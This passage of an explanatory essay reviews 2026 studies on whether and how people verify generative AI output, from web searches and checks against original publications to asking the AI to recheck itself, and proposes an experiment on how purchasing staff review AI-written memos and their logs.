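The experiments with photographs and patient histories gave people the extra information. At work, reviewers have to decide to look for it, and much less is known about how often they do.

Respondents to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) describe checking answers with Google and other websites. One of them searches for "reputable sources that echo what AI is saying". Such a search is likely to find the press release again, in another newspaper. Another respondent objected that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

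Specialists describe more demanding checks. *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on developing drugs. Five checked AI output against the original publications or with other tools, after encountering invented papers, wrong citations and inaccurate summaries. One never relied on a single AI tool, for fear that it would miss relevant studies, and another had stopped using AI to find literature. These interviewees worried that AI would miss evidence as well as misread it, which is unusual in this research. However, a second AI tool that searches the same databases may miss the same studies.

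*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) sorts the ways engineering students check an AI's solution into a similar range of categories. Some students solve the problem again by hand or compare the answer with the textbook, while others ask a teacher or classmate or search the web. Another category is asking the AI to check its own work, as Steven Schwartz did with the court cases an AI had invented.

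All of this evidence is self-reported. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have recorded whether reviewers who have an AI system's own evidence also consult other sources. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) comes closest. Its participants answered questions with a chatbot and a web-search button available, and software logged the other sites they visited. The researchers rejected the simpler method of asking people after each question, partly because people might not admit to using other sources. In a pilot, participants abandoned the search engine behind the button and used Google instead, so at least some people will leave the supplied tools when those tools don't suit them. But the participants were answering questions with a chatbot's help, not reviewing a finished piece of work and its log.

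*Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, included a group who judged claims using their usual tools. They saw no AI answer, so their task differed from that of a reviewer deciding whether a plausible memo needs another look.

The gap comes partly from how researchers design these experiments. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, list access to different information as one of the main reasons a person and a model might do better together than either would alone. They criticize some experiments for ruling this out, which limits what people can contribute. The experiments on supplied evidence had good reason to do so, because researchers can't control what participants know if participants can telephone anyone they like.

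An experiment on reviewers could keep some of that control. Researchers could give purchasing staff a set of memos with complete logs, plant a false press release in some and an incomplete query in others, and provide a register, the raw order table and a colleague they can phone. They could then record which sources each reviewer consults for each memo and whether what they find changes their decision.
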